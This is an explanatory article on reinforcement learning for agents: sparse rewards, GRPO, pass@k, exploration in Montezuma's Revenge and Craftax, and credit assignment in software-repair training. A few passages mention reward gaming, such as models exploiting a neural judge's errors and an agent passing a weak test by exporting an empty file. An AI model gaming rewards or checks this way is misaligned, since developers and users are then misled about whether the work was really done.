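# Why unfamiliar tasks and sparse rewards are hard for reinforcement-learned agents

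## How reinforcement-learned agents are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call such a program an agent because it acts in a series of steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Many of the method's best-known early successes came in board games and video games. Developers of language models now rely on it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

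Reinforcement learning has two long-standing weaknesses that result from how agents are trained. An agent learns from its successes, so it learns little if it almost never succeeds. What it does learn may also be of little use on a task unlike any it has practised.

### One attempt at a task

One standard training task is to fix a bug in a code repository, such as an export function that crashes on dates before 1970. The agent receives the repository, a written description of the bug and a command line. It works until it submits a fix or runs out of time, and then a script runs the project's tests. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of agents trained on long interactive tasks, the agent uses a shell inside a container (a sealed-off, disposable environment) for up to 80 turns, and the project's own unit tests are the only check on its fix.

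The *state* is the whole situation at a given moment: the contents of the files, the installed software, and the text exchanged so far. The agent sees only the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the state for a language-model agent as the record of all its earlier actions and observations.

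An *action* is what the agent does at one step. For software agents, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) lists file inspection, code edits, shell commands and tests. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wolfe's overview of current practice, *Agentic RL*, treats each token as an action at the lowest level, with a run of tokens making up a command. The training formulas work at the token level.

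The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has seen. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers written together as θ.

A *rollout*, or episode, is one complete attempt at a task. *FC-SWE* (2026), which presents a training method for software agents, defines a bug-fixing rollout as starting from the repository's original state and ending once the checking program has evaluated the submitted patch. Each rollout gets its own container so that agents don't interfere with each other's work by editing the same files.

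The *reward* is the number that the scoring procedure hands out, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual definition, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

In the bug-fixing task, every reward before the last is zero, so without discounting, the return from every step equals the final reward, called an *outcome reward*. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) sets this reward to +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise, while *Explore More, Drift Less* gives 0 for a wrong patch and −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or no patch. Some developers have replaced the tests with signals that take less computation, such as a patch's similarity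 to a known fix, but according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running the code gives the most faithful reward for this kind of work.

### From reward to a better policy

Nobody has to tell the agent which actions were right. The *policy gradient*, the basic training rule, needs only the rollout and its reward. For each action that the agent took, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this action becomes more probable in that state. The algorithm multiplies the nudge by the reward, adds up the nudges over the whole rollout and takes a small step. As Xi and colleagues write it:

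$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here J is the policy's average reward, τ is a rollout, R(τ) is its reward, and 𝔼 is an average over rollouts from the current policy. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The division offsets the extra weight that common actions would otherwise get from being sampled more often.

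Suppose a rollout of forty commands fixes the date bug and earns a reward of 1. The rule makes all forty commands more likely, including the six that the agent wasted on the wrong file. If a rollout fails, a reward of 0 changes nothing, while a reward of −1 makes every command less likely, including the sensible ones. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the useful commands from the useless ones, because the useful ones appear more often in successful rollouts. Santana notes that the estimates are noisy because each return depends on everything that happened later in the episode, so learning may need a great many episodes.

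To reduce noise in the updates, the algorithm can subtract a *baseline*, the expected reward, from the actual reward. This doesn't change the average direction of the update. With the baseline, passing the tests counts for more on a bug that the agent fixes once in 100 attempts than on one that it fixes 95 times in 100. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. For language models, that network is typically about as large as the model itself.

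*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task G times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token in the rollout receives this same score, which takes the place of R(τ) in the policy gradient.

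Suppose an agent attempts the date bug sixteen times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If four attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, it scores +3.87 and the other fifteen score −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect on the parameters. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to the update. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

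The full objective adds two brakes. In the version that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses, the algorithm maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

averaged over tasks. The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more probable the updated model makes rollout i than the model that produced it. Clipping the ratio removes the gain from pushing that probability much further in one go. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Developers disagree about that penalty: *Explore More, Drift Less* retains it for software repair, while *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration.

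Group sizes depend mostly on how much compute a rollout takes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per mathematics question, while *Explore More, Drift Less* cut its groups from 32 to 16 for software repair. GRPO is the most common choice for agents, according to Wolfe, but the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks. Their system splits very long rollouts into several pieces, so attempts at the same task can no longer be compared directly.

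### How developers build a language-model agent

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a current agent. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text; *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The result is the *base model*. Many developers of coding models then continue next-token training on material closer to the model's intended work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts this stage at hundreds of billions of tokens in several leading models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which documents two NVIDIA models, reports that the largest share of this material for the Super model, 41 percent, was software issues paired with the patches that resolved them. The Super model had therefore read many bug fixes before reinforcement learning began.

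The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations. These are complete examples of good answers or successful agent sessions, often written by a stronger model. The model then makes its own attempts in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks the result. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and runs submitted code against test cases. It does not use a neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

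Because training relies on automatic checking, much of the work is supplying tasks that can be checked. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and its developers use AI agents to build coding tasks from public repositories. One agent picks a starting point in the project's history and specifies which checks fail before the work and must pass after it, and which already pass and must keep passing. Another sets up the container and removes traces that would give the solution away. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. The developers attribute essentially all of their gains in this stage to better tasks and environments, but they kept the learning algorithm fixed, so the result doesn't show what a better algorithm would have added.

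In the stage that trained Nemotron 3.5 Super's agentic "teacher" model to work in terminals, repositories and search tools, each parameter update used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and each rollout could last up to two hours. A single update could therefore require up to 2,048 hours of agent time, most of it in parallel.

Game-playing agents often start with none of this preparation. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017, knew the rules and began with random moves. Starting this way can work in a game because there are few legal moves, a random game still ends with a result, and a simulator can play millions of games. In Santana's teaching example, a rabbit on a four-cell grid soon reaches a carrot by taking random steps. But random tokens will not fix a bug, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of typing one particular twenty-token command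 at random is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Even the language models that skip the demonstrations depend on pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The base model already scored 15.6 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77.9 percent over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts at practice problems.

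### Pass rate and pass@k

The *pass rate* on a task is the share of rollouts that succeed. Averaged over a set of tasks it goes by the name pass@1, and evaluators estimate it from repeated attempts: 8 per task for Xi and colleagues, 32 per problem for the Nemotron base models on several code and mathematics tests. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a task has pass rate p and the attempts are independent,

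$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that fixes a given bug 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of fixing it at least once in 16 attempts, a measure called pass@16. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record all failed.

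Agents with the same pass@1 score can differ greatly in how their successes are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but pass@10 is 50 percent for the first and 99.9 percent for the second. GRPO would get no learning signal from the first agent, because every group of attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures. It would get plenty from the second, whose groups would usually contain both.

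### Two ways for training to fall short

A reward is *sparse* when the current policy very rarely receives it. If an agent fixes a particular bug once in 10,000 attempts, a group of sixteen rollouts contains a success about 0.16 percent of the time, so on average only one group in more than 600 provides any training signal. At two hours per rollout, the first success takes about 20,000 hours of agent time. Practising the task therefore yields almost no signal, even though the task is in the training set and its tests work.

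The other problem arises with tasks outside the *training distribution*, the range of situations that the agent met in training. A task can fall outside it because of its subject matter, its tools or something else. The policy gradient sums only over states that the agent visited, so training changes the agent's behaviour in other states only as a side effect, through the parameters that all states share. This can help or harm. When Xi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in a simulated web shop, its score there rose from 28.6 to 86.5. In three environments where it had not trained, its score rose by between 2 and 12 points, but in a fourth, a simulated household, it fell from 26.6 to 24.1.

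Developers can spot a sparse-reward problem during training because the pass rate on the task stays at zero. Training pass rates don't reveal how an agent will handle unfamiliar tasks, since it may pass nearly every practice task and still fail on a kind of repository it has never seen. More practice on the old tasks may not help. The obvious fix is to add the unfamiliar task to the training set, if someone can build a test for it, but if the agent's first few thousand attempts all fail, the developers now have a sparse-reward problem.

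## Sparse rewards and the search for a first success

Whether a reward is sparse depends on the agent as well as the task. Given the same repository, tests and reward for a pass, one model might fix the date bug in half its rollouts, and a weaker one in one rollout out of 10,000. The reward is sparse only for the weaker model. If p is the pass rate of the current policy, M rollouts contain Mp successes on average. The reward is sparse when p is so small that Mp is near zero even for the largest M the developers can run. Because training changes p, a reward can stop being sparse once the agent has learned from a few successes.

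A flat training curve can have causes other than sparse rewards. A *delayed* reward arrives long after the actions that led to it. The test result for the date bug comes only after forty commands, so even a model that passes half the time, and gets plenty of rewards, has trouble working out which commands helped. A *noisy* reward varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. For example, a test that relies on a slow network connection might fail one run in five even when the patch is correct. A *badly specified* reward reinforces the wrong behavior. If the only test checks that the export no longer crashes, an agent can pass every time by exporting an empty file. More rollouts average out noise and eventually produce a rare success, but with a badly specified reward they only reinforce the wrong behavior further.

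### The odds of a first success

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, offers two choices at each step and has exactly one correct sequence. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability p = (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 rollouts on average. The first success can take much longer. The chance that n rollouts contain no success is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. After 1,048,576 rollouts, there is still a 37 percent chance that the agent has never succeeded. That chance falls below 5 percent only after just over three million rollouts.

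An agent that is good at each step can still fail almost every time if a task has enough steps. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 rollouts. At 95 percent it succeeds about once in 170, and at 99 percent more than once in three. A fairly small improvement per step therefore turns a policy that almost never gets a reward to learn from into one that succeeds often.

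These calculations assume that one mistake ruins the rollout. Most software tasks allow some mistakes, since several different patches may pass the tests and the agent can undo a bad edit. The real odds of success are therefore better than the formula gives, but they still fall quickly as more steps have to go right.

### Why all-fail groups teach nothing

When all N rollouts in a GRPO group fail, every reward equals the group's average. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Every score Aᵢ is then 0, and so is the group's contribution to the policy gradient:

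$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) = 0$$

The same thing happens if every rollout passes. When every rollout fails, giving failures a reward of −1 doesn't help, since the average becomes −1 too. If the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, that penalty still applies but carries no information about the task.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, work out which pass rates give the most signal. The chance that a group contains both outcomes is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. They also use the entropy of a pass-or-fail result, which measures in bits how much one result tells an observer, on average, who already knows p:

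$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p). It is positive below p = 0.5, negative above it and zero at 0.5, where H reaches its maximum of 1 bit. As p approaches 0 or 1, both terms of H approach 0. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a success provides about 10 bits, but the other 999 rollouts provide almost none, so the average is about 0.01 bits per rollout.

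| Pass rate | Entropy per rollout (bits) | Groups of 8 with both outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.08% |

The entropy column and the last column have the same values for a pass rate of 90 percent as for 10 percent. An agent that nearly always succeeds at a task has about as little left to learn from its reward as one that nearly always fails. In practice, much of a batch can go to waste. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software tasks with an ordinary version of GRPO, a batch of 64 yielded on average only 25.9 groups with both successes and failures.

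A 50 percent pass rate is not necessarily the best difficulty for every purpose. Entropy measures only how unpredictable the reward is, and a coin toss has high entropy even though an agent can't learn anything from it. Zhu and colleagues treat 50 percent as a target for the reward signal, not as a rule for choosing what an agent should study.

### Searching with a direction

The *deep sea* puzzle isolates the search problem. The agent starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid, and each step moves it down one row and either left or right. The reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right N times in a row to reach it. In the version that *ISL* (2019) uses, a random map decides which of two actions means "right" in each cell, so repeating one action doesn't work. Each move right also carries a tiny penalty. An agent that has never found the reward can learn from these penalties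 to go left, which makes it less likely to find the reward than an agent that moves at random.

With N = 20, this is the million-to-one task from above, but the grid has only 400 cells. An agent that reached at least one new cell in every episode would see the whole grid within 400 episodes. Random search takes long because it keeps revisiting the cells near the start.

Many standard algorithms explore by *dithering*, which means following the current policy but occasionally taking a random action. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that dithering needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with N. It proposes an alternative in which, before each episode, the agent randomly draws one set of estimates of every action's value from those that fit its experience so far, then follows them until the episode ends. The estimates vary widely where the agent has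 little experience, so an unvisited area sometimes looks valuable and the agent heads steadily toward it.

In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard algorithm could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. In that many episodes, random actions would be expected to succeed about six times at depth 14 and less than once at depth 17. The paper's method favours actions whose value is still uncertain, and the number of episodes it needed grew only with the square of the depth. On a grid of depth 250, where a random agent would need about 10⁷⁵ episodes, the method reached the prize in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each.

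Deep sea is easy to search systematically because the agent always observes which cell it is in. In a video game observed as pixels, almost every screen differs slightly from every earlier one, so the algorithm first needs a criterion for what counts as new.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the standard test of exploration was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting treasure in an underground temple. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed for the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. The first level has 24 rooms, and the key is in the first of them.

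The deep Q-network (DQN), an early algorithm that learned many Atari games from the screen alone, scored 0 here after 200 million frames. It estimates the future reward of each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes acts at random. Until it finds a reward, it has no data showing that one action is better than another.

Bad luck alone doesn't explain DQN's score of zero. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. At the usual four frames per step, a purely random player would get about 100 rewards in 200 million frames. DQN also needed to learn from these rare rewards, and it didn't. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that the early failures were not necessarily failures of exploration,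 because later algorithms with no special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points.

**Counting visits.** An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small grid, the algorithm can count visits to each cell and pay a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to screens that almost never repeat exactly. They trained a model to estimate the probability ρ of seeing a given screen, then checked how far that estimate rose, to ρ′, after the model had seen the screen once more. From the two numbers they calculated a *pseudo-count*:

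$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more viewing raises the estimate from 1 percent to 2 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If the estimate rises only to 1.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 99. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so the first screen earns about 0.05 and the second about 0.005.

With this bonus, a DQN-style agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most published agents at the time averaged close to zero. The gain was smaller across a set of 60 Atari games, where a different algorithm failed to do much better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

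Another way to detect novelty is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next and give the agent a bonus for prediction errors. But an agent can then collect bonuses forever by watching a screen full of static, which is never predictable. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw a version of it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their setup sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so when the agent was near a doorway, it was unpredictable which room it would end up in. The agent went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

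Their own method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The first has random parameters that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent visits, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error is small on familiar screens, because the second network has trained on them, and large on new ones. Since the correct output depends only on the current screen, randomness in what happens next doesn't inflate the error.

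RND averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Even agents trained on the bonus alone, with no game reward, consistently found more than half the rooms. The run without a bonus is a fair comparison for RND because it played the same game with the same base algorithm. Most of these runs used nearly 2 billion frames, about ten times as many as DQN had, so RND's score can't be fairly compared with DQN's.

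RND never found a positive reward in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game with very rare rewards. It also rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which ends behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The agent therefore has to save two keys for the final doors, even though using them on easier doors would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is enough for exploring short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for coordinating decisions over long periods.

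Exploration bonuses also run out. If an agent explores half of one corridor and then wanders into another, the bonus in the first corridor may be gone before the agent has seen the rest, leaving it no incentive to return. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this *detachment* and suggests it is a large part of why Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm built for directed exploration, scored only 100 points. A related problem, *derailment*, occurs when an agent tries to return to a distant place. The random actions that help it explore also knock it off the long route it must repeat.

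Go-Explore keeps an archive of the interesting places it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries new actions, adding any new places to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a policy to follow that route reliably. In a 20-by-20 Deep Sea grid, random search has to get twenty steps right in a row. An agent that could restart from any cell it had reached would need to get only one new step right at a time, and it could try both actions in every cell in at most 800 steps.

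*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. The researchers first had to patch the game software, which reported a reward of −1 million when the score counter overflowed at a million. No earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger this bug. Returning to an archived place is simplest when a simulator can save and reload its state, which is possible in a game but not in many real tasks.

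### Craftax and what training from nothing can now do

*Craftax*, a newer test, is a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights down through a series of dungeon levels to a final boss on level 8. It has 67 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a maximum of 226. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains that the game awards points immediately, but an episode can last 100,000 steps, and any of the 43 actions has no effect if its requirements aren't met. According to the Craftax project page, one of the game's creators, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours to complete every achievement in one run.

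Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, measured how sparse these rewards are for an untrained policy. In 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, a randomly initialised network made a wooden pickaxe fairly often, placed a stone in about 1 percent of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4 percent. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. A run of 1,000 episodes is too short to distinguish an achievement unlocked once in 5,000 episodes from one that is never unlocked, but many of these 53 need tools that a random player is very unlikely to make.

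Cornelisse then trained a network of 14 million parameters from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. It reached 162 points, made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6. Seven months earlier, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) had stated that no trained algorithm was known to have got past the first four levels. An agent that starts from random play can therefore now learn long and varied tasks, at least in a fast simulator.

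Craftax rewards intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show that agents can now find a single distant reward. Learning one step makes the next more likely. An agent that reliably makes a wooden pickaxe will soon dig up stone, and with stone it can make a better pickaxe. Cornelisse describes this in terms of *reachability*, which is how likely the updated policy is to stumble on something new. If the game had rewarded only beating the final boss, the untrained network would almost certainly have found no reward to learn from.

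Even with these intermediate rewards, the last ones in a chain remain hard to reach. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained an agent on Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 22 achievements. After 10 billion steps, the agent obtained nearly every achievement in each episode but collected a diamond, which comes at the end of its chain, in only 35 percent of 10,000 test episodes.

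Exploration bonuses are less clearly useful in Craftax than they were in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), a variant of PPO with no bonus did about as well after a billion steps as versions of PPO and RND that used one. Agents can still learn a good deal from bonuses alone. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trained agents on Craftax-Classic with a new kind of bonus and no task reward. These agents unlocked more achievements than agents trained with RND. A bonus probably matters most when the game's own rewards are too far apart for the agent to reach through ordinary variation in its behaviour.

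Twenty billion steps is also far more than is practical for training software agents. At 80 turns per rollout, it would amount to 250 million attempts at fixing bugs. Developers of language-model agents rely instead on a base model that already succeeds some of the time. If the base model never succeeds, training runs into the same problem that DQN had in the first room.

### A stable run that learned nothing new

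Verma (2026) describes such a case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub with tests for each fix. The agent worked through a command line in a sealed container and received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise.

The first run collapsed. Within 30 updates, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choice of tokens is, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and the model's answers shrank to about four tokens. In nearly every group, all the rollouts failed, so the group contributed no gradient. The run had no other term that could change the model, so the few groups with a success must have caused the whole change. A few lucky rollouts are weak evidence of which actions were good, and nothing in the setup limited how much they could change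 the model.

Over five more runs, Verma adjusted the training settings and added partial rewards for things such as running commands and producing a code change. The last run stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. By then only about 5 percent of rollouts passed any test, the average reward had fallen from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181, and the best scores came from the same tasks as before. The partial rewards had solved the problem of groups with identical scores, but they were badly specified because they rewarded activity even when the agent repaired nothing.

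If every task had a pass rate of 5 percent, about a third of all groups of eight would contain both a pass and a failure. The actual share was probably smaller. The list of best-scoring tasks didn't change, which suggests that a few tasks supplied most of the passes while the rest stayed near zero. Passing one test is also easier than fixing the bug, so the rate of complete fixes may have been below 5 percent.

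Verma limits the conclusion to this model, these tasks and this reward, and other results support that caution. Zhu and colleagues trained a different 14-billion-parameter setup on another collection of software tasks. Their baseline model took 300 updates to reach its peak of 27.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. With their own training method, the model reached that level after 170 updates and later peaked at 29.5 percent. A model of this size can therefore learn from pass-or-fail rewards on software. But the two projects used different training tasks, algorithms and hardware, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Verma considers the sparse reward the main cause of the failure, but also blames the small number of tasks, the model's limited ability to reason about a whole repository, and a final reward that didn't identify which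 of about ten turns had made the difference.

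## Why longer tasks give a weaker training signal

Verma's agent took about ten turns per bug and received one number at the end. To learn from that number, a training algorithm has to work out which turns led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*. GRPO barely does this, because it gives every token in a rollout the same score, whatever the token contributed. In a longer rollout, that score covers more actions and gives less information about each one. Longer tasks also have more chances to fail, which makes successes rarer.

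### One score for forty actions

Suppose the agent finds and fixes the date bug in one attempt, but the attempt fails because a needless edit at command 38 breaks another function. GRPO's update makes all forty commands less likely, including those that found and fixed the bug. Similarly, when an attempt passes, the update makes the commands wasted on the wrong file more likely.

Such errors cancel out over many rollouts, but slowly. Suppose the agent opens the right file early in half its rollouts, and passes 30 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Because each result is all or nothing, the agent needs about 300 rollouts for the ten-point difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Opening that file is also only one of many choices the agent makes in each rollout.

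*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes this happening to web agents. The training method kept only successful rollouts and taught the model to imitate them. Agents allowed up to 20 steps initially learned to associate going back a page and trying random links with high reward, and they recovered only after several rounds of training. The 20-step limit still helped on a complex content-management site, where the agent needed to explore, but made little difference on a simpler forum site.

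Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, estimate how fast the noise grows with length. With reward R, baseline b and H turns, the policy gradient from one rollout is

$$\hat g = (R - b)\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_H)$$

where z₁ is the gradient of log π for the action at the first turn, z₂ for the second, and so on. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the reward, their variances add up, so the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to H. A task with four times as many turns then needs about four times as many rollouts for an equally precise update, even if the agent passes just as often. A learned critic, such as PPO's second network, can give different turns different scores, but Zheng and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the growth because the sum still has H terms.

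### When every part has to succeed

The agent usually passes longer tasks less often, which weakens the training signal far more than the added length alone. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with n parts, which the agent gets right independently, each with probability p. It calculates the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the update from a single rollout, which is the size of the update's average divided by its standard deviation. At a ratio of 0.1, the random part of the update is typically ten times as large as the useful part. Averaging M rollouts multiplies the ratio by √M, so raising it to 1 takes 1/ratio² rollouts.

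Let xᵥ be the nudge that the policy gradient would give the parameters for the agent's action on part v, measured along one direction. Its average is zero, but it is correlated with success on that part, and μ stands for the average of xᵥ times the part's result (1 or 0). With an outcome reward of 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, the update is

$$Y = I \sum_{v=1}^{n} x_v$$

where I is 1 only if all n parts succeed. Each term contributes μ on average from its own part, multiplied by p for each of the other n − 1 parts, so the average update is nμpⁿ⁻¹. The variance shrinks more slowly, roughly as n²pⁿ, because the rare successes produce large updates. Leaving out constants,

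$$\text{SNR} \sim \frac{n\,p^{n}}{\sqrt{n^2\,p^{n}}} = p^{n/2}$$

This is the outcome-reward part of the paper's Theorem 5.1. The number of rollouts needed scales as one over the square of the ratio, so it grows as p⁻ⁿ, which is exponential in the number of parts, n.

For example, suppose a single parameter sets the agent's log-odds of getting any part right, and the probability p of doing so is currently 0.8. The gradient of log π is then +0.2 for each part it gets right and −0.8 for each part it gets wrong. On a task with 40 parts, a perfect rollout moves the parameter by 40 × 0.2 = 8, but only about one rollout in 7,500 is perfect, and the rest don't move it. The average change per rollout is about 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.09, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.012.

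If the agent instead gets a separate reward for each part, and this reward affects only the action that produced it, each correct part contributes its own 0.2 whether or not the others succeed. If the agent can attempt all 40 parts regardless of earlier mistakes, it gets 32 right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the ratio is about 13. If the parts form a chain, so that nothing after the first mistake counts, it gets only 4 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The ratio is then 0.9, which is still more than seventy times the ratio with the outcome reward.

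| Parts | Chance that all succeed | Ratio, outcome reward | Rollouts to reach a ratio of 1 | Ratio, reward per part (separate parts) | Ratio, reward per part (chain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11% | 0.35 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 86 | 8.9 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.012 | 7,500 | 13 | 0.90 |

Lengthening a task improves the training signal when its parts can be attempted independently, because each rollout then contains more graded attempts. If each part depends on completing the one before it, the signal eventually stops improving as the task gets longer, because the agent rarely gets far enough to be graded on the later parts.

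An intermediate option is to score the whole rollout by the fraction of parts done correctly. By the theorem, its ratio is about 1/√n under some conditions on how the parts depend on each other. The ratio falls with length because a success on part 7 also raises the score given to a mistake on part 12. In the example with 40 separate parts, the ratio is 0.08, which means about 160 rollouts. The theorem does not include a baseline, however. Subtracting the average reward would raise this 0.08 to about 0.7, while the outcome reward's ratio would stay at 0.012. Either kind of partial credit therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of rollouts needed, and the choice between them matters less than the theorem alone suggests.

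*Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same exponential result in a similar model, where training directly on H steps with an outcome reward requires a batch size that grows exponentially with H. Even without noise, the improvement from each update would shrink exponentially as H increases.

Both analyses describe a fixed policy, but training changes p. If p rises to 0.9, the 40-part task in the example needs about 67 rollouts instead of 7,500. Both analyses also assume that a mistake on any part is final. In software work, the agent can often fix its mistakes, so the number of commands in a rollout is a poor estimate of n. A better estimate is the number of things the agent must get right and can't fix later.

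### Rewarding progress

Fu and colleagues use one reference solution to give partial credit on a task whose parts nobody has marked. A language model breaks the solution into *reasoning points*, such as deriving a particular equation. The agent then makes its own attempt, which the training code cuts into segments. A second language model counts how many points the agent has reached by the end of each segment, and the reward for a segment is the increase in that count. The paper calls this *progressive point matching*.

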